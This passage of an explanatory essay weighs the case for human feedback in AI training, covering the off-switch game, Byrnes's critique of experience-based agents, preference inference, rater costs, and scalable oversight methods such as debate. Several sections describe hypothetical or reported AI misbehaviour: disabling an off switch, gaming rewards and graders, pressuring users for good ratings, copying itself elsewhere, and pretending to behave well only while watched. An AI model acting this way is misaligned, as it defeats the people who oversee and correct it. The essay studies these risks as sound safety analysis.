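Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she thinks only of her own output, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her. The robot concludes that θ is above 0.5. If it considered all values equally likely beforehand, its best estimate is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her output is worth only 1, but a robot that understands she is teaching infers that she hardly minds which it makes. It produces 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.04 on her own output and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

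A person who knows that a machine is learning from her can therefore tell it more than someone it only observes, which is a reason to prefer interaction to existing records. But the human in this example makes something and never judges the robot's work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also divide the game into a learning phase and a deployment phase, and the robot works unsupervised in the second. Their model shows that human input is valuable, but that input need not be feedback or continue for long.

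### The off-switch game

The same four researchers used an assistance game to study how people can correct machines. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this. Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

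*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human. The robot can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

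| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If the action is worth −10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who always judges rightly | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Defer to a person who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 6 − 10e |

Deferring to a human who judges perfectly is worth three times as much as acting without her, because she blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. The robot doesn't need a built-in tendency to obey, because its goal is to benefit her and her decision is evidence of what would do so.

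If she is wrong with probability e, the robot should defer only if 6 − 10e is greater than 2, which means e must be below 0.4. This is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the robot believes the action is good with probability p, and p is above one half, it should defer only if e is below 1 − p. A robot that is 99% confident, for example, has no reason to consult anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

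Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether its action is good or bad. A robot that is certain of its goal defers only if the human never errs. In their example of a justified refusal to defer, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

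Their model of mistakes is more realistic than a fixed error rate. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. RLHF uses the same S-shaped curve for comparisons. When β is 5, she misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time and one worth +1 or −1 about 45% of the time, so she errs more often when less is at stake. Real people's mistakes may not follow this pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

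The researchers also report that making the robot less certain than its evidence warrants strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Another limitation, which bears directly on training, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal in the game. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

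The game partly supports the argument from correction by giving a reason why a capable machine might accept being corrected. But it assumes a robot whose aim is to serve the human, and doesn't show how to train one. It also describes only one decision by a finished machine. The human approves or blocks an action while the robot is in use, and the robot need not have learned from her before.

### Byrnes's critique of learning from experience

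Like Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes expects reinforcement learning agents, not language models, to become the most powerful AI systems. But Byrnes (2025) argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that their two-level scheme, in which users' satisfaction adjusts a reward made from measured signals, would fail to steer such agents.

Byrnes's simplest objection is that an agent can game measured signals. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If it counts the user's score in a Spanish exam, the agent can bribe the examiner. The user's complaints may not correct this, even though her satisfaction is the top-level goal, because her report of satisfaction is also a signal and the agent could pressure her into giving a good one. Byrnes imagines a scheme that picks weights for a hundred signals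 and calls it "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because he thinks every possible combination would be dangerous.

A fitness app could not carry out most of these tricks. Byrnes is writing about agents that can act widely and competently in the world, and his thought experiments show that the reward would favour cheating by such an agent. They do not establish whether training would lead an agent to discover how to cheat, or how capable it would have to be to do so.

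His next objection would apply even if the reward were perfect. Many reinforcement learning agents choose their plans with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. Training brings the estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new ones, which an inventive agent keeps creating. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though taking it would feel good and trigger the brain's reward. Some people with an addiction even take medication that removes the drug's pleasure, which amounts to editing their own reward. We approve of that, but a programmer who had written an agent's reward function would not want the agent to edit it. The reward corrects the estimate only after the agent has carried out a plan, which is too late if the agent has already copied itself to another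 computer.

This objection applies wherever the reward comes from. An agent that learned entirely from human ratings would also have to predict its ratings, and its predictions could go wrong in the same way.

Finally, Byrnes explains why Silver and Sutton have succeeded so far despite these problems. Developers train an agent, look at what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they dislike the result. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent scored points by going round in circles, and its developers could have added rewards for passing checkpoints along the course. Byrnes calls this a great approach for today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can plan around its developers' intervention, just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. Such an agent might behave well only while people were watching. It might first make clumsy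 attempts at deception, but Byrnes fears developers would patch those and carry on.

Byrnes is more confident in his conclusion than his argument justifies. He says that a powerful agent of this kind that seemed nice would almost certainly be pretending, unless someone invents a technique that doesn't yet exist. His argument shows that nothing in the scheme rules out such pretence, but not how likely it is, and he reports no experiment. The cure he is looking for is a reward function, not human ratings. It would make an agent care about people for their own sake, as some unknown part of the human brain's reward seems to do, but he says he hasn't found it.

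Byrnes makes an exception for current language models. When a chatbot behaves kindly, he thinks people can take this as some evidence that it isn't faking, because it learned its habits from human writing. He attributes the tolerable behaviour of today's models more to human text than to human ratings. His critique is therefore a stronger argument for keeping human data than for keeping human feedback.

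### Can people correct the reward in time?

Silver and Sutton answer such worries by saying that people can correct the reward as concern appears. Byrnes quotes a fuller version from DeepMind's podcast, where Silver said that a system would change course "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips" if its overall goal is to support human well-being and it understands signs of distress. Silver added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained to be done.

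The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both expect powerful agents to learn mainly by reinforcement learning. Both accept that one fixed measured signal would be a bad goal for a general agent, that the first version of any reward will probably contain mistakes, and that the result should be good for people. Silver and Sutton write that user feedback could help "to identify and correct any misalignment", so they too accept the argument from correction.

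They also disagree about whether harm will become visible while people can still undo it, and whether the agent will leave their means of complaint alone. Silver's answer requires both. These assumptions are reasonable for the fitness assistant, whose user can recover from a few late walks, but neither is safe to make about an agent that can foresee the complaint. Silver and Sutton give no reason why such an agent would let the complaint go through, and this is the largest gap in their proposal.

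In the two-level scheme, the agent's task is to bring about good reports, so it gains by forcing the user to give them. The off-switch game shows what this scheme is missing. It is an assistance game, in which the robot's task is to do what the human wants, and her reports are evidence of what that is. A robot that is trying to find out what she wants gains nothing by forcing a report, because a forced report isn't evidence of what she wants. But as Byrnes would point out, somebody still has to find a training procedure that produces such a robot.

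Even a prompt and honest complaint can come too late, as with a dangerous medicine. Leike and colleagues mention emails that a personal assistant should never write and a cooking robot that might use poisonous ingredients. An agent has to learn to avoid such mistakes without ever making them. A person who reads the recipe beforehand can help, but Silver and Sutton want to move away from this kind of prejudgement.

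Silver and Sutton also treat it as an advantage that agents could find effective strategies which people fail to appreciate. Byrnes points out that another DeepMind group, which developed a training method called MONA, describes almost the same thing as a danger. He thinks both views are right, because a plan that nobody understands may be better than any human plan, but nobody can check it. He considers MONA's restrictions too limiting for very capable AI, so he doesn't claim to have a way of keeping the benefit without the risk.

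### What behaviour can reveal about preferences

The argument from goals assumes that people can communicate what they want. In Russell's version, they do so through their behaviour, but behaviour depends on what a person wants and how well she pursues it, and both are unknown.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) define a planner p as something that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because for any R one can define a planner that ignores it and always produces π.

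A woman eats a slice of cake every night. She may want to do exactly this and be good at getting what she wants, she may want the opposite and be perfectly bad at getting it, or she may want nothing and be following a fixed routine. A friend would probably say that she enjoys cake, would also like to lose weight, and has little willpower in the evening. All four explanations predict that she will eat cake again tomorrow, and watching her for another year will not show which one is right.

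Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would express the explanation. By that measure, the three crude explanations are about as simple as any explanation could be. The friend's is longer because it has to include when her willpower is weak and how weak it is. Every explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and plans in reverse. The proof that the crude explanations are simple assumes a "reasonable" programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are complex rests on informal argument. Without further assumptions, an agent cannot rule out that picking the wrong explanation would lead to a loss at least half as large as the worst possible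 one.

This problem also affects human feedback, because choosing between two answers is a kind of behaviour. RLHF gets round it by assuming a particular planner, one that usually picks the answer it values more and makes random mistakes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that human mistakes are often systematic. People choose differently when a question is framed differently, for example, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. If raters regularly mistook confident-sounding answers for better ones, a reward model that assumes random mistakes would score confidence as something they value.

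Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these, but people seem to share many of them, which is why the woman's friends would mostly agree about her and the cake. If she says she wishes she could stop, an observer who assumes that people usually mean such remarks can rule out most of the strange explanations. That assumption is modest, and their result is probably less of an obstacle in practice than in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will suffice.

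Their result counts against the view that more ratings will eventually reveal what people want. It does not support leaving people out either, because somebody has to choose the assumptions. But a designer could do that once, before training starts, without judging a single output.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and doubt that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They note that most alignment work, including RLHF and assistance games, assumes that people's values can be measured on a single scale. In their view, people often form preferences on the spot, out of reasons and values that may not fit on one scale. Someone choosing between a job near her parents and a better job abroad may have no settled trade-off between family and career for a machine to discover. Preferences also change over time and differ between contexts,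 so it's unclear which ones the machine should satisfy.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general-purpose assistant, for instance, should act as a good assistant would. Such standards can conflict with users' preferences. A student who wants to finish her homework may prefer a tutoring program that gives her the answers, and her ratings would train it to do so, even though a good tutor would make her work them out.

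Under this proposal, the standards still come from people, but from their agreement about what a tutor should do rather than from each student's reaction to each answer. People could write these standards down before training and have something else check whether the system meets them. So if Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, the goal still concerns people, but the case for collecting millions of individual comparisons is weaker. They describe their paper as a critical review with a research agenda, and don't claim a decisive argument for any single thesis.

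They also question whether an advanced AI system must maximise expected utility, as the robot in the off-switch game does. They think developers could build more tool-like systems, whose preferences are consistent within a task but don't add up to one overall goal. The usual reason for expecting a machine to resist being switched off is that it could not achieve its goal afterwards. That reason would be weaker for a system with no overall goal, which would weaken part of the argument from correction.

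### From human goals to human feedback

An AI system's goal can concern people, and come from them, without anyone giving feedback on the system's outputs while it learns. A thermostat keeps people comfortable, and one person sets the temperature in advance. The robot in the office-supplies example learns what the human wants by watching her make two items. A language model learns a great deal from people's writing about what they want. The robot in the off-switch game consults a person after its training is over.

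The argument from goals leads to human feedback only with the further premise that some mistakes in the goal become apparent only in what the system learns to do, that only people can recognise them, and that people must correct them during training because afterwards would be too late. With this premise, the argument from goals incorporates the argument from correction.

The first part is plausible for open-ended tasks. Leike and colleagues cite early Atari experiments in which agents learned to exploit a reward model that had stopped receiving feedback. They recommend continuing the feedback so users can close such loopholes as they appear. In chess, by contrast, the rules define winning completely before training begins, and nothing the program learns can show that checkmate was the wrong goal.

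The second part is harder to establish. The Atari experiments don't support it, because each game has its own score and a program that read the score would have exposed the cheating without human help. Emails and business decisions have no such score, but another AI system that had learned from earlier human judgements might still detect that something was wrong. Showing that it couldn't would require comparing its mistakes with those of people on the same tasks.

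Whether the third part holds depends on how long training lasts. If a system stops learning before its release, people can still block its actions, or withdraw and retrain it. That may be enough for mistakes they notice and can reverse, but not for an agent that has learned to hide what it is doing. The agents Silver and Sutton have in mind never stop training, so every user complaint can be training feedback. Such agents need human judgement for as long as they run, though Silver and Sutton expect "a small amount of human data" to be enough.

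## Cost and scale: the case for human judgement only where automatic checks fail

If a system needs only "a small amount of human data", as Silver and Sutton expect, developers still have to decide where to use it. The middle position in the dispute is that human judgement is scarce and should be used only where no cheaper check is reliable. On this view, programs should check whatever they can, AI judges should handle the cases where tests show that they agree with people, and people should judge the rest. Liu and colleagues treat human feedback as a limited resource whose use developers should plan as carefully as an experiment.

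Human judgement can be scarce because each judgement costs money, a training run can produce outputs faster than anyone can read them, and some outputs may be too difficult for the available people to assess. More money solves the problem of price and eases the problem of speed, but it may not help if no expert can judge the work.

### What an hour of judgement costs

AI companies rarely publish what they pay raters, so most figures come from recruiters' advertisements. Mercor, a start-up that finds experts for AI companies, took on over 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. It offered up to $45 an hour to a video editor, $150 to poets and $250 to dermatologists. By October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, according to Bloomberg reporting cited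 in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

These rates are at the high end of the market. Mercor, which has an interest in looking generous, puts its own average at $111 an hour and the industry's at $31, according to Dagens PS's Swedish business report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Rates also vary greatly for similar work. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed $300 an hour at one platform and $24 at another, both for work in law, medicine and finance. Workers may also receive less than advertised. Dagens PS cites a Finnish broadcaster's report on a company that offered Swedish speakers at least €26 an hour, while workers described earning as little as €3.

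Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of what AI companies pay Mercor, so an hour that earns an expert $111 would cost the company about $160 to $185. A 15-minute assessment of one answer would then cost $40 or more. An ordinary rater on $31 an hour earns about $1 for a two-minute comparison of two short answers.

It is less clear how scarce the experts are. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says that demand is three to four times what his company can supply. But the founder of another such company told Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people for the research organisation Epoch AI, that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the difficult part is managing them and controlling quality. One problem is that experts can secretly hand the work to a chatbot, leaving the developer paying expert rates for AI feedback. A Mercor spokeswoman confirmed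 that the company had caught some contractors doing this.

### Paying people to build automatic checks

AI companies increasingly pay people to build tests rather than to judge answers one at a time. They buy environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise, and tasks with graders attached. Barber and Denain describe one environment that is a copy of Airbnb's website. The model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and a program then checks its answer.

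A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, and buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

A $2,000 task can cost less per attempt than a $40 human judgement because the developer can use its grader repeatedly. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model attempts each task 64 times per training run and that developers use the task in five runs. The grader then scores 320 attempts, so a $2,000 task costs about $6 per attempt and a $200 task about 60 cents. Mechanize sells environments and wants customers to buy better ones, but its assumptions could be off by a factor of three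 without changing the comparison much.

People still have to make sure that automatic checks work. If a model fails a task every time, the task may be impossible, so a company may ask another person to solve it without seeing the answer. Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that it takes many rounds of revision to stop models from gaming a grader, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix.

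Spending has moved quickly in this direction. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a manager at Scale AI, a large data supplier, as saying that over half of its training work involves reinforcement learning, up from less than a quarter six months earlier. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the industry, gives a rough estimate from investors and insiders that spending on all kinds of training data exceeds $10 billion a year, most of it from about five companies. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

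These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $1 billion it had discussed spending would be a few per cent of its computing bill for the year. Price therefore explains why a developer wouldn't pay a lawyer to grade arithmetic, but not why a company with such a budget would stop asking lawyers about law. The argument for rationing human judgement depends more on speed and competence than on price.

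### More outputs than anyone can read

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt before the model can take its next step. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write short stories using a strong AI model's scores for roughly 100,000 samples. At ten minutes per story, a person would have needed about 16,700 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to score them.

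A hundred people could score that many stories in a month, but training would have to pause while they worked. The model writes new stories after each adjustment, so the raters can't score them all in advance. If each batch of scores took a day, a run of 700 steps would take nearly two years.

Agents that work on long tasks make the problem worse. Mechanize expects a single attempt to run to about half a million tokens soon, and estimates that the computing for 64 such attempts would cost $480. Half a million tokens is roughly 375,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 25 hours to read one attempt and 1,600 hours to read all 64, which would cost almost $180,000 at Mercor's average rate. Checking only the finished work would take far less time, but the reviewer might not notice that the agent had cheated to produce it.

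Developers can also push people to work faster. A contractor who spoke anonymously to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* described a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she went over it. This is one person's account, but it illustrates how demanding more judgements per hour can make them less careful.

### Making expert feedback go further

The reward model in RLHF eases the speed problem, but only until over-optimisation sets in, when its score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. Ye and Benton studied how little expert feedback it takes to keep a reward model useful, by repeating these steps:

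1. Train the policy against a cheap reward model.
2. Stop when the expert's own scores begin to fall, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Ask the expert for written criticism of the policy's latest work.
4. Use the criticism to improve the reward model, then resume training.

The experiments used two tasks that no program can grade. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the first experiment in a research project on AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both cases, the cheap reward model was a copy of the weaker model being trained.

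Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. Ye and Benton count these gains as 100% and report each cheaper method's share of them.

| How the reward model learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 39% |
| Advice or examples in its instructions | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
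| Further training on the expert's criticism | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

Putting the expert's advice into the instructions helped the weaker model but did nothing for Haiku, which already graded fairly well. Further training helped both models. When Ye and Benton trained the story grader on the expert's scores alone, the policy learned to exploit the grader within 200 steps each time. A grader trained on only the expert's written criticism did as well as one trained on both the criticism and the scores.

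Asking for written criticism instead of scores can reduce the number of judgements needed without reducing the hours of work. A language model writes a page of criticism almost as easily as it gives a score, but a person takes much longer. If criticism takes a person half an hour and a score takes ten minutes, needing a tenth as many judgements cuts the hours by about 70%, but needing a third as many saves no time.

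The stand-in expert limits the result in other ways. Claude Opus both supplied the feedback and measured the improvement, so the stories got better by its standards, but no human readers checked whether they were better. Ye and Benton acknowledge that their expert is a simplification, that they studied only two tasks, and that they ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was also much more capable than the model it supervised, so the experiment is evidence about experts who are too few or too slow, and did not test the case where the model is more capable than the expert.

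Another way to save effort is to choose which outputs people judge. Liu and colleagues show that, under the formula RLHF uses for comparisons, a comparison gives the reward model the most information when its result is hard to predict. The relevant factor is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer. It is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when p is 95%, so an even match can be about five times as informative. Ye and Benton tested a related approach of asking the expert about stories that the cheap grader scored inconsistently or wrongly, and found it no better than choosing at random. But they tried it only with the few examples that fit into a grader's instructions, and it might work better with thousands of comparisons.

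### Feedback that users give anyway

Users already react to what a chatbot writes, and developers don't have to pay them for it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use the user's next message as feedback. In one example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no". The model says yes but adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words.

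Their method shows the model this complaint and has it recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. The signal for a token is

log P(token | conversation and complaint) − log P(token | conversation)

For example, if the complaint reduces the probability of the extra words from 60% to 6%, the signal is about −2.3, and training makes the model less likely to write them next time. This uses no rater or separate reward model.

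Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four open models on 14,000 real conversations. On AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares answers, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it also improved slightly at following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult maths and coding prompts. These are modest gains from data that developers usually throw away. But users can only complain about mistakes they notice, so the method is likely to improve tone and format more than it reduces subtle errors, such as those in a tax calculation.

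### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

An AI judge can label thousands of outputs cheaply, but its labels may be systematically biased. Developers can have people measure the bias on a small sample, then subtract it from the overall estimate. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people would prefer a short answer to a long one. An AI judge labels 10,000 cases and picks the short answer in 70% of them. The judge and a group of people then each label another 500 randomly chosen cases, and they disagree on 100. In 70 of these, the judge picks the short answer and people pick the long one. In the other 30, the reverse happens. The judge has overstated the preference for short answers by 40 cases in 500, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 62%.

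The uncertainty of this estimate has two parts, one from the AI labels and one from the correction:

variance = 0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + (0.20 − 0.08²) / 500 ≈ 0.000021 + 0.000387 = 0.000408

In the second part, 0.20 is the rate of disagreement and 0.08 is the overstatement. With n human labels and no AI judge, the variance would have been 0.62 × 0.38 / n. The two variances are equal when n is about 580, so the developer's 10,000 AI labels added about as much precision as 80 more human labels.

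A better judge might disagree with people on only 25 of the 500 cases, choosing the short answer in 20 and the long one in 5. It would then overstate the short answer's win rate by 3 points, and the same calculation would give a very different result.

| | Judge disagrees on 20% | Judge disagrees on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 62% | 67% |
| Margin of error, 500 human labels alone | ±4.3 points | ±4.1 points |
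| Margin of error, with the AI labels | ±4.0 points | ±2.1 points |
| Equivalent number of human labels | About 580 | About 1,850 |

More AI labels would hardly help in the 20% case, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the correction. Even an unlimited number would make the estimate only about as accurate as one from 610 human labels. If the judge disagreed with people on more than about 23% of cases and still overstated by 8 points, this simple correction would be less accurate than ignoring the judge. AI labels save human effort only to the extent that they agree with people, and a developer needs human labels to measure that agreement.

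The method also corrects an average, while training uses individual labels. Knowing that the judge overstates by 8 points doesn't show which of its 10,000 labels are wrong, and a reward model trained on them would learn the judge's bias towards short answers. The correction can go out of date too, because a policy in training drifts towards whatever the judge overrates. The judge may then be wrong more often about later outputs than about the 500 that people checked, so developers would have to keep drawing fresh samples, as Ye and Benton did with their expert.

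### When people can't assess the work

All of this assumes that the human labels are right, which becomes doubtful when the model knows more than the rater. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who helps to train models, said he wrote problems that he expected no model to solve for two years, and ChatGPT answered them in half an hour, according to Dagens PS. He can presumably still check those answers, but the harder case is an answer that even he couldn't check.

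Researchers call methods for this case scalable oversight. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by breaking it into easier ones and giving those to copies of the current model. Together, the person and the copies can do more than the model alone. The model then learns to give their combined answer directly, and the person uses copies of the improved model to answer still harder questions. Iterated amplification is closely related to the chain of assistants that Leike and colleagues proposed.

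*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, with a simple program standing in for the human. The training examples showed the model only how to join two short routes into a longer one, never a correct route for the whole network, but it did about as well as a model trained on the correct answers. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used real people. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries until it had covered the whole book, so raters could judge each step without reading everything. The results were sensible, but they matched the quality of human summaries for only about 5% of books. Dividing a book into parts may lose more information than dividing a route does.

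In debate, two models argue for different answers, a person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who couldn't find the truth alone can recognise it when an opponent points out the flaw. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

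Those judges lacked information, which a debater can supply by quoting the story. A lack of ability may be harder to fix. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the test to maths, coding and logic in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, with weaker models in place of human judges. Debate worked better than having a single model argue for a randomly assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. But when the judge had all the information from the start, debate did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer alone.

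Weak-to-strong generalisation requires less of the supervisor. A strong model is trained on a weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included, in the hope that it will learn what the supervisor was trying to teach instead of copying the errors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers, it reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor. The approach did much less well at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is what a reward model has to do.

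A developer might chain such methods, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) measured how models of different ability performed in four oversight games and estimated how often such a chain would work. For a system 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, the estimated chance of success was about 52% for debate and below 14% for the other three games.

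Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may argue or judge better. The researchers could tell whether the supervision worked because they knew the right answers or had some other way to score the result. A developer who needs scalable oversight because nobody knows the answer can't run the same check, even with newer models.

### A ceiling, and judges nobody has checked

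Someone who shares Silver and Sutton's view can object that the middle position still limits AI to what human judges can recognise, and only lowers the cost of reaching that limit. In the worked example, the correction moves the estimate from 70% to 62% because it treats people as right in every disagreement. If the question were which answers are true, and the AI judge was right more often than people on those 100 cases, the correction would make the estimate worse. Debate has a similar limit, because it rewards arguments that the judge can follow. A move like one of AlphaZero's long-term sacrifices might lose a debate if neither side could explain its benefit in terms the judge understood.

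The objection applies only where no better check exists, because the middle position doesn't send other cases to people. In chess, for example, the result of the game settles whether a sacrifice was good. The ceiling remains for work with no such result, but experiments on debate suggest that it can rise, since judges recognised answers they couldn't have found alone. Nobody has shown that it can keep rising as models improve.

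People who want more human judging can object that the middle position trusts AI judges on the strength of a small sample. A sample of 500 gives a good estimate of an average but can easily miss rare failures. If the judge approves something dangerous once in 1,000 cases, there is a 61% chance that a sample of 500 will include no example. A developer would need about 3,000 human labels for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Ye and Benton also found that when they trained against the cheap grader without correcting it, its scores kept rising after the expert's scores had begun to fall. A developer who watched only the grader's scores would have seen nothing wrong.

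This objection is strongest where a single mistake does serious harm. A few hundred labels may be enough for a story-writing model, whose worst errors are bad stories, but the developers of the cooking robot that might use a poisonous ingredient would need either many more human checks or a specific test for poisons. How much human judgement the middle position saves therefore depends on both how often the AI judge agrees with people and how harmful the errors missed by a small sample would be.

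## How human feedback was automated, and what people did next

Since at least 2009, before today's language models existed, researchers have automated one part of human feedback after another, from approving an agent's moves as it played to deciding which of two answers is less harmful. In most cases people then took up a different task, so this automation is weaker evidence that human feedback is a temporary convenience than if it had left them with nothing to do.

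### A person at the keyboard

The simplest kind of human feedback is live approval, where a person watches an agent and rewards it as a trainer rewards a dog. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built such a system, called TAMER. They wanted agents to learn tasks where mistakes can do serious damage, such as driving, and people who couldn't program to be able to teach the agents.

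The trainer has one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how strongly the trainer will approve of action a in situation s, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't use the game's score. It also doesn't add up future rewards, as reinforcement learning normally does, because a good trainer considers the long-term effects before pressing a key. If she presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, since she may have stopped paying attention.

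Some tasks move too fast for a person to judge each action. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to climb out, and the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer pressing a key is responding to a moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that range equally likely. An action that lasted from 0.45 to 0.30 seconds before the press therefore gets 37.5% of the credit (0.15/0.4).

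Nine people used a method called TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents cleared about 66 lines on average in the third game. An earlier method that learned from the score cleared 5 lines at that stage and took 120 games to reach 50. But automatic methods did far better when they had thousands of games to learn from. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new players from the best existing ones, cleared 586,103 lines after 3,000 games, nearly 9,000 times as many as the TAMER agents.

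Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent more. This looks like the ceiling that Silver and Sutton warn about, but TAMER's simple linear model may also have been unable to represent better play. Knox and Stone suggested relying on people early in training and on the game's score later. After the trainers stopped, the agents kept playing, using learned predictions of what the trainers would have approved.

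### Judging less than 1% of the behaviour

An agent may need thousands of hours of practice to play an Atari game well, and nobody can watch all of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) fitted a reward model to people's comparisons of the agent's behaviour, so people had to judge less than 1% of it. RLHF later applied this method to language.

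While the agent practised to increase its predicted reward, a person compared pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better one, and the reward model kept retraining on all the choices so far. The contractors took three to five seconds per choice. For the Atari games they made 5,500 comparisons, which cover only three to six hours of play.

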